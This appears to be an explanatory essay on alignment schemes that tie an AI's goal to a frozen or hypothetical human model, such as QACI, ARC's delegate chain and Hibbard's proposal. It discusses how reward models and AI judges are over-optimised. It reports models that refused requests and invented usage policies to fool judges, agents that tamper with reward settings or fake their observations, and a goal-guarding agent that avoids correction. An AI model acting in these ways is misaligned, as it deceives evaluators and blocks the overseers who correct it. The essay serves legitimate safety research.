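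The AI wouldn't need to predict H_limit's ethical views. ARC expects nearly all long chains to favour the same policy for now, which is to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use these. This assumes that people are fairly easy to keep safe while the AI competes for influence, that they accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for instructions, and that they reason sensibly at each step. Small errors could add up along the chain, but ARC replies that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become.

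### How the chain is meant to resist manipulation

The delegates would live among AIs that could manipulate them, so ARC has each future judged by someone who does not live in it. A person in another possible future questions the AI about that future and then rates it. If the AI makes a future's inhabitants easy to please, the rating therefore does not improve.

Outsiders could interfere too. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement. Five years later the viewer decides to spend their life making paperclips, and can find no point at which their thinking went wrong, so asking them would not reveal the manipulation. But beforehand the viewer had no strong preference between this advertisement and many others, and in nearly all the futures where they watched something else, they would dislike the paperclip plan. An AI that averages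 over futures that seemed equally good at the start would disregard the one odd conclusion.

Averaging can also fail. If people could think clearly only in air of roughly the usual composition and slowly lost their minds in anything else, they would go mad in most possible atmospheres, so the average would favour the judgement of the mad. ARC tentatively suggests giving more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to.

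Christiano acknowledged that separating the judge from the inhabitants also creates a difficulty. A later delegate may notice that the AI made a mistake years earlier and that another choice would have left everyone better off. Saying so would in effect favor a history in which she never exists, but if she keeps quiet because she likes her life, the AI loses its incentive to make the better choice.

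ARC presented all this as a sketch, neither fully precise nor necessarily desirable. An answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online exchange, describes another, more direct plan for using ELK. Developers would train AIs on how much people like the AIs' proposed actions, and use ELK to tell those people important facts that only the AI knows. This is close to ordinary RLHF with better-informed raters, and the judgements come from live human input.

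### Asking one day in the past a different question

Tamsin Leake and colleagues at Orthogonal, a research group, returned to a goal written entirely in mathematics. Most of their plan, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), depends on one day of ordinary office work before the AI starts.

On that day, a computer generates a file of random data, perhaps a gigabyte in size, and sends it to the user. This file is called the question. The user has a day to respond and then saves a file called the answer. The AI's program does nothing until the answer arrives. It then starts up with a goal defined by what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else that day.

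These two files identify the user, but the AI doesn't learn her values from them. A long random file is practically certain to be unique, so within a mathematical description of the universe it can pick out one computer, on one day, with one person in front of it. To find out what that person would write, the AI can use any evidence, including later interviews with the user or scans of her brain.

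Suppose the imagined question asks for a good goal for the AI. Few people could answer that in a day, but the user knows how the scheme works and may reply with a mathematical expression that contains another query, such as "here are my notes from the first day, please continue". The AI then has to consider what she would have written on the same day if she had received those notes. That answer may contain a further query, and so on until one of the imagined users returns a finished goal.

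Unlike Christiano's single long deliberation, the chain starts each round with the user as she was that morning, with no memory of earlier rounds apart from the notes. This should limit how far her character can drift, but she loses anything she learned but couldn't write down. Space for the notes is unlikely to be the main problem, since a gigabyte holds about a billion characters.

Accidents might be a problem, because over millions of imagined days the user will occasionally be hit by a lorry, or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and submit nonsense that happens to be valid mathematics. One suggested precaution is to put slightly different questions to a thousand imagined copies of her at each step and discard the garbled replies. Other variants use a longer interval, or a group of researchers in place of one user.

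### How QACI finds the day and scores an action

Leake and Persson turned this outline into formulas. The hard part is to say what it means to replace a file in a world that the AI knows only as a huge mathematical object. They use a pair of programs, f and g. Given a complete state of the world, w, the program f separates the file, b, from everything else, τ. The program g puts the world back together with another file, b′, of the same length:

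f(w) = (b, τ) and g(b′, τ) = w′.

The pair counts only if f can recover the new file from the new world, so that f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every possible b′. Many pairs will pass this test, including some bizarre ones, so the formula gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to run, and to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. It also searches for the earliest suitable place where the file appears, in case someone later makes a copy to impersonate the user.

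Other files, recorded before and after the question, help identify the right universe and the right moment. The answer must include a signature, a long code calculated from the answer and the question, which links each imagined answer to its question.

An answer, once evaluated, is a scoring function, u, that gives each action the AI could take a number from 0 to 1. Since the AI can't be certain that it has found the right person, the formula considers many possible locations and combines the results. The simplest way is to average them:

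Score(a) = Σ_u P(u) × u(a),

where P(u) is the weight of the locations that lead to u. Suppose one scoring function has 90% of the weight and gives action A 0.8 and action B 0.6, while the other has 10% and gives A 0 and B 1. A then scores 0.72 and B scores 0.64, so the AI chooses A. A wrongly located "user" still gets a vote in proportion to its weight. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule in place of the average, to make it harder for some of the scoring functions to gain influence by threatening others.

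The AI gives a single output and then halts. Leake expects that output to be a program that builds and launches a more capable AI, because no other output is likely to score as well.

### Why the past should be safe from the AI

The argument that the AI can't game QACI rests on the order of events. The AI runs after the day is over, so nothing it does can change who the user was that morning or how she would have responded to another file. Like the hour-old envelope, the user's past self is fixed before the AI acts, but she can answer new questions. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, QACI is meant to be uninfluenceable.

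The AI should also have no incentive to fool itself. If it simulated the user carelessly and got an answer that was easy to satisfy, its true score wouldn't change, because that depends on what she would really have written. Leake adds that the mathematical expression ignores all input from the AI and always gives the same result, so the AI has nothing to hijack.

This is a good argument against manipulation that works on users who click thumbs-up, but it applies only to the day that really happened. The goal comes from a long chain of hypothetical days, which could contain programs the user should not have trusted. The formula must also identify the intended person, because otherwise the AI will serve someone else's judgement just as faithfully.

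Even with a correct formula, the AI doesn't know its goal at first, and it may need to act in the world to gather evidence and computing power. Supporters expect it to be careful, since it can guess that the user would dislike widespread damage. Critics replied that making an AI this careful is already most of the problem. Another commentator worried that the AI might be so unsure of its goal that it never does anything.

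Leake and Persson believe their formalisation covers most of the critical details, but a few parts remain provisional, including the rule for combining scores. The larger gap is the AI itself, which Leake assumes does its best to solve a mathematical problem, has no other goal, and can affect the world only through its one output.

### Judging tomorrow by the people of today

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed another way to stop an AI from gaining by changing the people who judge it. He would evaluate outcomes at one point in time from the perspective of people at a different point. The AI learns a model of the world, including the people in it, and uses the people as they were at an earlier time, m, to value what it expects to happen later. In simplified form, the value of an action a is

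V(a) = Σ_x P(x | a) × v_m(x),

where x is a possible outcome and v_m(x) is the value that the modelled people of time m give it.

Suppose the AI that assigns hospital beds has two plans. One shortens waiting times. The other leaves them as they are and persuades patients that waiting is good for them.

| Plan | Rating by people at time m | Rating by people after the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the waiting times | 8 | 7 |
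| Persuade patients to like waiting | 2 | 10 |

An AI that uses the later ratings will persuade the patients, while one that uses the ratings from time m will shorten the waits. ARC applies the same principle when it separates judges from inhabitants, but it takes its judges from other possible futures, whereas Hibbard takes his from an earlier time.

Hibbard's judges evaluate outcomes with the values they already have, so they don't need centuries to think or an infinite computer. This makes the proposal simpler but gives the judges less chance of discovering that they were wrong.

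Updating the human model by moving m forward would bring people's new views into the goal, but an AI that maximises its current utility function has a reason to prevent or steer any update that would change that function. Hibbard recognised this as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, and proposed avoiding it with agents that model themselves as well as their environment. So his approach doesn't require a permanent snapshot, but any update has to be part of the agent's design from the start.

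### How coherent extrapolated volition differs

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from 2004, is better known than any of these proposals and easy to confuse with them, because it also defines the goal by what people would want under better conditions. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains the underlying idea as extending a person's present way of making decisions in certain directions, such as knowing more, having time to consider more arguments, or having more self-control. CEV applies this to humanity as a whole and defines the goal by where the results agree.

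CEV describes an ideal without specifying which data would represent each person or what computation would carry out the extrapolation. Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI specify a person and a procedure, and accept whatever the procedure outputs. For example, Arbital's description of CEV excludes arguments that hack the person's brain, so anyone implementing CEV would have to define which arguments those are. In the other two proposals, the person inside the computation has to recognise and avoid such arguments. That person could also decide that CEV is right and output a version of it as the AI's goal.

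| Proposal | What is frozen, and when | How faithful the model must be | Whether anyone can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 proposal | One person's brain, at the time of the scan | Very: the definition requires an emulation that still reasons like the person after a very long time, though the AI only has to estimate its verdict | Living people can't. The emulated person can change their mind before giving a verdict |
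| ARC's chain of delegates | Today's user's choice of the first delegate | Moderately: the AI has to predict people's simple preferences over short periods and roughly what later delegates would want | Yes, if the AI keeps people safe and waits for their decisions, as intended |
| QACI | One person on one day before the AI starts | Very for the final goal, since errors can build up over many imagined days, though rough guesses may do at first | Living people can't once the day is over. Later imagined days can correct earlier ones |
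| Hibbard's proposal | The values of the people alive at a chosen time | Enough to predict how those people would value outcomes they have never seen | Only through updates that the design provides for |

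## Can an AI exploit a human model that it cannot change?

An AI can't make a frozen human model more compliant or trusting over time, because nothing the AI shows it has a lasting effect. But the AI can still get an undeservedly high rating if it finds a plan that the model already overrates.

### Unalterable does not mean hard to fool

Suppose the designers of the hospital AI freeze a reward model trained on the ethicist's 300 rulings, and the AI carries out whichever plan the model rates highest. The argument that this will go wrong has five steps:

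1. The model is wrong about some plans. The 300 rulings don't cover every way of assigning beds, so the model fills the gaps with whatever patterns fit. If the fair plans happened to come with longer reports, it may treat length as a sign of fairness.
2. The AI can query the model as often as it likes. The ethicist might read ten plans a day, while a copy of the model can rate millions overnight.
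3. The model doesn't remember being fooled. If the ethicist discovers that a padded report misled her, she will read the next one more suspiciously. The frozen model will give padding the same high mark every time.
4. The AI keeps the plan with the highest rating, whether the plan earned it by being good or by being overrated.
5. If the AI compares enough plans, the winner will probably be one that the model badly overrates.

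The first four steps are hard to dispute for any reward model in use today. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth, which depends on how large the model's errors are and where they occur. If the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, the top-rated plan may still be excellent.

The argument holds even if the AI has no influence over its goal. A frozen reward model is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, but its goal may still be a bad one. Freezing the model doesn't make its errors harder to exploit, and an AI that finds one can exploit it for as long as the model stays frozen.

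A plain list of verdicts is safe from this kind of search, but only because it can't judge new plans at all.

### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong described an extreme version of the problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines a malicious, superintelligent AI that can only design possible futures and show them to people, along with the steps that would bring each one about. If people approve of a future, it happens. A future is far too complicated to inspect fully, so the AI can design one that passes every check and hide terrible suffering where nobody looks. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

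The argument also holds without a malicious AI. The design is a possible future whether or not anyone sets out to create it, so an unlimited search for the future that inspectors rate highest could find it too. Christiano's 2012 proposal inspired the idea.

Armstrong allows that good futures may be much more common than siren worlds, which need both the suffering and the means to conceal it. But he also describes marketing worlds, which needn't hide anything sinister. Everything in a marketing world is there because it impresses the inspectors. People in a happy society don't constantly announce that they are happy in case someone is watching, but people in a marketing world might, because it would raise the rating. A future designed to be good will therefore tend to get a lower rating than one designed to look good.

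In the discussion of the essay, a critic objected that the argument doesn't show that top-rated futures are worse on average than futures that merely pass inspection. If looking good and being good are correlated closely enough, the top-rated future may also be one of the best. A reply focused instead on whether the search is large enough to include any siren worlds. Suppose that one future in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren world. A search through 10^110 random futures would find about ten billion acceptable ones and almost certainly no siren worlds. A search through 10^125 would find about 100,000 siren worlds, which would outscore the acceptable futures because they are unusually good at passing inspection. These invented numbers illustrate how a larger search can help at first and then do harm.

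Another reader doubted that anyone could encounter a siren world, arguing that no computer can search through whole futures. Armstrong answered that people might ask an AI to predict the results of a decision, glance at the prediction and approve it. The AI would then be choosing what they see, much as in the original story.

### An AI that works for the evaluation

Turner and Baker (2022) argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* that the problem is what such an AI is trying to do. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing both, while the other cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work and good behavior, and he uses a mental model of her to choose his plans.

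At first the two children act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives better marks to plans that involve being near him. So the child spends less effort on his work and more time near the teacher. As he becomes far more intelligent, he finds stranger errors. Perhaps drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a score of ten million, when a good plan usually gets eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for such a trick, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

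The second child exploits his mother's judgement without influencing her, and an AI could do the same with a snapshot. Turner and Baker add that the evaluator can be a mathematical function that no machine ever runs, so the objection also covers a goal defined by a hypothetical computation if that computation rates plans. They expect a superintelligent AI with enough plans to choose from to fool even an evaluator of something as simple as planting flowers, so they don't think the difficulty comes from the complexity of human values.

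Turner and Baker's argument doesn't apply to every AI that uses an evaluator. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the afternoon and chooses the one that sounds most fun isn't searching for errors in their own idea of fun. Turner and Baker object to making a high evaluation the AI's only or main goal, and recommend giving the AI the underlying values instead.

A critic replied that this alternative has a similar weakness. Someone teaching an AI to value diamonds may accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and a capable AI would then pursue that mistaken value just as hard. The critic also pointed out that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect if the AI isn't capable enough to exploit its errors. Both points are reasonable, but the second offers little long-term reassurance about a snapshot, because a snapshot can't improve and may not be good enough for a more capable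 AI.

### Limiting the search

Armstrong concluded that an AI should search less. It could choose at random among all the futures that people would find acceptable, which assumes that siren worlds are rare. It could also look at only a limited number of futures. A thousand random ones would almost certainly include no siren world, but probably nothing worth having either, and he guessed that finding a good one would take at least a trillion.

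He also suggested considering only the results of, say, 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2^25 futures, or about 33.5 million. That is too few for a siren world to turn up by chance, but the set is fairly likely to include a good future because the decisions matter. This works only if none of the decisions leads to an AI that itself tries to pass the inspection.

That condition may be hard to meet. One commenter imagined people deciding whether to buy shares in a small AI company that would later build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI is more likely to exist if people buy the shares, so it has a reason to make its future look attractive to anyone who inspects it beforehand. If the inspectors look at a random spot on the Earth's surface, the AI could cover the planet with billboards in favor of building it. Another commenter thought that AIs with slightly wrong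 goals are more likely than AIs with the right ones. If so, futures that look good but are as bad as siren worlds would be common, and choosing at random among acceptable futures would not be safe.

Quantilisation limits the search more precisely. The AI takes plans from a trusted source, such as a record of what competent people do, ranks them with the human model and picks at random from a top fraction. Suppose one plan in a million from the source would be disastrous, and the AI picks from the top 1%. In the worst case, the model places every disastrous plan in that top 1%, which contains 10,000 of every million plans. The chance of disaster is then one in 10,000. Picking from the top 0.01% would give higher-rated plans, but the worst-case chance of disaster would rise to one in 100.

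A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay described quantilisation as an adjustable trade of capability for safety, and noted that it still needs a source of trusted plans. An AI restricted to roughly what competent people already do may be no help with a problem they have failed to solve. A cautious AI may also lose out to rivals that search without limits.

### How true quality changes as the search gets harder

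Researchers cannot test a search through all possible futures, but they can measure what happens when they optimise a language model to score highly on a reward model. With enough optimisation, the score often keeps rising while the true quality of the model's outputs falls, an effect called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough ratings from people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model's answers for high scores from the smaller models, and treated the large model's scores for the same answers as the true reward.

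In the simplest kind of search, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The more answers there are, the more the winner tends to differ from what the language model would ordinarily write. A standard measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed the formula

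R(d) = d(a − bd).

Here a gives the early benefit of searching, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| d | Answers to choose from, roughly | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 it is back to zero, the average for an answer chosen without any search, and beyond that point searching gives worse answers on average than not searching. Reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to one question, which nobody would generate, but if b is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, after about 150 answers. In the experiment, b was larger for smaller reward models.

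Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall but followed a different formula, d(a − b log d).

Random error alone does not explain the fall. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. For an answer that scores x points above average, the expected true quality above average is

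x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 points above average is really 5 points better on average, while one that scores 6 is really 3 points better. The scores exaggerate, but choosing the higher one still pays. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may continue to reward length after extra words have stopped helping.

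An imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so searching cannot exploit the error, however long it continues. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which true reward keeps improving, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

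Developers usually limit the search during reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and at any given divergence the true reward was no better than without it. Stopping early is useful only if developers know roughly when true quality peaks. They can't learn this from the snapshot's score, which is still rising when true quality starts to fall.

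The experiment probably understates the problem, for two reasons. It compares one reward model with another, so it doesn't capture differences between the large model's preferences and what people want. The language models were also too weak to work out a strategy for fooling the reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may not hold for AIs that can.

### How much search a set of judgements can support

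Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far developers can push a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. If there are M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Once K exceeds log M, further search can't raise the maximum gain and may cause over-optimisation. More data raises log M very slowly. Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it only from about 12.6 to 13.3. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

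In the paper's mathematical model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve, so comparisons provide information only about the answers they include. An AI can do no better than choose the best of those answers, and the highest of many draws from a bell curve increases very slowly as the number of draws grows. The model is a simplification, since real answers resemble one another. Still, its formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people.

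A reward model frozen after M comparisons can therefore give only a limited amount of useful guidance, however capable the AI that uses it becomes. The result doesn't cover an emulated brain, which could think about an answer it had never seen.

### Reward models and AI judges since 2025

Over-optimisation has persisted beyond the methods in which researchers first measured it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in RLHF, in training directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and in choosing among finished answers.

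One possible improvement is to replace the reward model with a language model that reasons before it gives a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts were treated as correct. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Other language models were then trained to get high scores from these judges.

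The judges that didn't reason led to ordinary over-optimisation, in which the judge's scores rose while scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with both, but when the researchers read these models' answers, they found a systematic trick. The models refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added an assessment calling the refusal appropriate.

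The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which scores answers for the popular test Arena-Hard-V2. An 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the test's creative writing comparisons and ranked above stronger models such as o4-mini. The instructions used to train the judges already included a rule against answers designed to get high scores, because Liu and colleagues had seen such answers in early trials.

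On ordinary accuracy tests after training, the reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more often than the other judges did, but models trained to score well with the reasoning judges behaved very differently from models trained with the others. Designers who test a snapshot on typical cases may therefore learn little about how it will perform once an AI starts searching for its mistakes.

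Some judges can be fooled without a long search. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty replies that contained no answer. GPT-4o accepted a reply with only punctuation, such as a colon, as correct up to 35% of the time. The words "Thought process:" fooled Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B in 60% to 90% of cases. These judges are now old, and the paper's own judges, built to resist such replies, did much better. But a frozen human model can't be repaired this way after someone discovers a new trick.

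Searching over the wording of instructions can have a similar effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case reported by Wahi (2026), in which a new prompt raised a score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the wording of the explanations but was no more precise at identifying defects.

A KL limit may also fail to prevent the problem in time. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Much of the damage appeared early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33%, while the KL divergence rose only from about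 0.001 to 0.007. A limit strict enough to prevent this would have prevented almost any learning. Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal without increasing KL divergence much.

### Using several models and penalising doubt

If one human model has blind spots, designers could use several and distrust plans that the models score very differently. Suppose three models give plan A scores of 8, 7 and 8, and plan B scores of 10, 10 and 4. Plan B has the higher average, but an AI that goes by the lowest score will choose plan A. This protects against a plan that exploits blind spots in only two of the models. But the AI will also reject plan B if the plan is excellent and its low score comes from a blind spot in the third model.

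A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay proposed training many evaluators on different information and favouring plans that all of them rate highly, but suspected that a superintelligence would still find a way around them. Turner answered that the AI would still be trying to trick the evaluators, so adding more of them wouldn't remove the conflict. The idea has some experimental support. Aouad and colleagues cite several experiments in which combining reward models or scoring cautiously reduced over-optimisation.

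The benefit of using several models depends on whether they make different mistakes. The invented usage policies described by Liu and colleagues fooled all three of the training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a committee of them would have approved the policies. Several snapshots of the same ethicist would probably share even more errors, because they would all inherit hers. Snapshots of different people would share fewer, but designers would then have to decide whose judgement counts when the people disagree about values.

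An AI could also lower each plan's rating in proportion to how uncertain it is about that rating. The AI must know which ratings are least reliable, because halving every rating would leave the same plan in first place. Turner and Baker object that estimates of uncertainty contain errors too, and that a wide enough search will find plans that the AI is wrongly confident about. Armstrong became more optimistic about siren worlds. When asked years later, he largely agreed that careful modelling of uncertainty and preferences could deal with them, though he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful. Lowering uncertain ratings also makes the AI avoid unfamiliar plans, including good ones.

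Developers could also keep one model out of the AI's goal and use it only as a check. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is less likely to exploit a helper model if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output. But the check becomes less independent each time developers use it. If they retrain the AI until it passes, they select for AIs that pass, including any that should have failed.

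### Asking for a goal instead of ratings

An AI can search for plans that fool a judge only if the judge's verdict depends on those plans. Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI can prevent such a search by asking the emulated person to work out a goal for the AI without looking at anything the AI has produced, which also leaves the AI no series of ratings to exploit.

Giving the person more time to think is not enough if they still rate plans. Turner and Baker consider a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years on each plan before scoring it. They argue that, among the enormous number of possible plans, at least one would impair everyone in the group and lead them to return a huge score. Keeping the AI's plans out of the deliberation removes this danger. Christiano's preferred version doesn't keep them out completely, because the emulated person may watch a simulation of the AI before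 choosing a number.

The person could make the same mistake even without any contact with the AI. With unlimited computing power, they might search through possible futures for the most attractive one and find a siren world. To avoid this, they would have to know about the danger and limit their search.

The answer can also bring the problem back. If the person returns a utility function, that function is also a fixed evaluator, and the AI will look for the outcome it rates highest, which may be one it overrates. The person could reduce this risk by returning a more cautious goal, perhaps one that limits how hard the AI may search, but the AI's safety then depends on how well the person understands the problem.

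This remedy also requires a human model that can deliberate. A reward model can only return a score, and today's digital twins capture too little of a person to deliberate on their behalf.

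## How can the computation that defines the goal be protected from the AI?

An AI that searches for plans the human model overrates does not change the model. It could also interfere with the process that scores plans, for example by rewriting the stored model or giving it false information.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that give the AI no reason to tamper. They don't expect isolating the model on a secure computer or encrypting it to keep working as AIs improve, because a capable enough AI may get around most defences. They show theoretically which incentives a design removes under stated assumptions, but don't test whether trained systems behave accordingly.

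### Rewriting the stored model

The program that calculates an AI's score usually runs on an ordinary computer, and the AI may be able to reach it in unexpected ways. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves. An AI playing the game could use the bug to set its own score.

Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. The AI walks around pushing rocks and diamonds, and its reward depends on what is in a goal area:

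reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are a = 1 and b = −1. By mistake, the AI starts with settings that reward rocks instead. A user stands next to its starting square, and if the AI walks over her square, the settings change to the correct ones. Two switches on the floor each flip a setting between −1 and 1 when the AI steps on them.

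An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the rewards it will receive under whatever settings are in place at the time. Its best plan is therefore to set both settings to 1 and collect all the rewards.

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist. The AI judges the future by the settings it has now, even if they will have changed by the time the future arrives. If Sₜ is the state of the grid at time t, θₜ the settings at that time and k the present moment, the two objectives are

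ordinary agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

current-objective agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; θₖ),

where both sums cover the time steps after k. A current-objective agent gets no credit for flipping a switch and then collecting whatever the new settings reward, because it still values the result by the old settings.

However, new settings would change what the AI does later. Designers can build the AI to account for this in its plans or to ignore it, and the results are very different.

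If the AI plans around future changes, it can foresee that meeting the user would make it start collecting diamonds. That would be a bad outcome by its current settings, so it walks around her, stays off the switches and collects rocks.

If the AI ignores future changes, it plans as though it will always follow its present settings. Meeting the user then does not affect the value of a plan, so the AI has no reason to avoid her. It passes over her square and collects diamonds from then on.

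Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. At each time step after the AI has finished, the scores are:

| Agent | What it does | Score by the settings it ends up with | Score by the correct settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both settings to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current-objective, plans around changes | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
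| Current-objective, ignores changes | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The AI that guards its goal does worse, judged by the correct settings, than the one that tampers with it. It would guard a snapshot with no mistakes very well, but it resists correction as much as sabotage, since either would lead it to pursue something else later. A design that protects a goal from the AI can therefore also stop the people who set the goal from correcting it.

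Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the goal from accidents matters more than letting users change it. An AI that ignores future changes would walk over the square just as readily if a thief stood there with different instructions. It also has no reason to seek correction. In the gridworld, the user is on its path, but if she stood in a far corner, the AI might never reach her and keep collecting rocks.

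Both designs assume that the settings affect the world only through the AI's own actions, and that the score depends on the state of the world rather than on what the settings later become. The first assumption fails if people or other AIs can read the settings, and the AI might then change them to look more cooperative. For an AI that plans around changes, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise it might alter them just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions often won't hold completely, so designers have to consider each case separately.

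Designers could also end up with one kind of agent unintentionally, through their choice of training algorithm. Earlier analyses cited by Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions the AI goes on to take, may produce agents that plan around changes. They also suggest that Q-learning, another standard algorithm, may produce agents that ignore changes, because it learns from the actions that currently look best.

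### Feeding the model false evidence

A frozen model of the hospital's ethicist might remain unaltered and still approve a terrible week at the hospital, because the AI has put false waiting times in the database the model reads. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

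In another version of the gridworld, the AI sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square, which is like taping a small picture to its camera lens. The AI gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

Judging the future by the reward function's current settings doesn't help here, because the settings never change. The reward function works as designed, but it is given false information.

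Bill Hibbard, who proposed having today's people judge the future, also suggested a remedy for this. The reward should depend on what the AI believes about the world, not directly on what its camera shows. An AI that plans ahead needs to predict what it will see next. The taped-on diamonds move with the camera and disappear if the AI clears its lens, so to predict this correctly, the AI has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. A reward based on those beliefs would be zero, because the AI would believe there were no diamonds in the goal area.

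The difficulty is in reading the AI's beliefs, because different predictive models can store the same belief in different formats. If an AI is 90% confident that a diamond is in the goal area, one model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the format and nobody updates the reward function, the function will reward the opposite of what it should. An AI that plans around future changes may therefore try to prevent its own predictive model from being updated. An AI that ignores such changes has no incentive to interfere, but its designers still have to update the reward function when the format changes.

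If the reward function scores some beliefs too highly, the AI can also score well by coming to hold them. So the remedy works only if the reward function correctly determines from the AI's beliefs whether the AI has done the task. This is close to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI to report what it knows. The ethicist can judge a table of waiting times, but neither she nor a model of her can judge a neural network's internal state until someone translates it.

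The AI's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has succeeded, because its beliefs can contain only what it could infer from what it has seen and done. If no camera, record or patient ever reveals that a bed went to the wrong person, the AI's beliefs won't reflect the mistake.

In theory, a reward function that depends on the complete record of observations and actions can avoid the problem. It could give reward only if the AI takes one step up, walks right to the goal area and stops. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a reward function exists whenever some fixed procedure reliably does the task. But if designers knew the procedure, programming it directly would usually be easier.

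Giving the reward function a separate camera as a safeguard can strengthen the AI's incentive to tamper. When they share a camera, the AI has some reason to keep the view clear because it needs the information too. If the reward function has its own camera, the AI can block it without losing its own view.

### A mathematical fact or a machine's output

Designers could write the goal in Christiano's 2012 proposal in two ways that look almost the same. They could tell the AI to maximise the number that a certain server prints when it finishes running a program, or to maximise the number that the program returns, without mentioning a server.

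Under the first version, the AI can replace the server with one that prints a huge number. This gains it nothing under the second version, because the goal depends on what the program would return if it ran correctly. Just as breaking every calculator would not change how many primes there are below a million, a machine's failure cannot change that result.

Some people object that no AI could carry out the simulation that QACI describes. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers that the designers don't need to know their own values, only to point to them clearly enough. A very capable AI would learn a lot about human values anyway, because it would learn a lot about the world.

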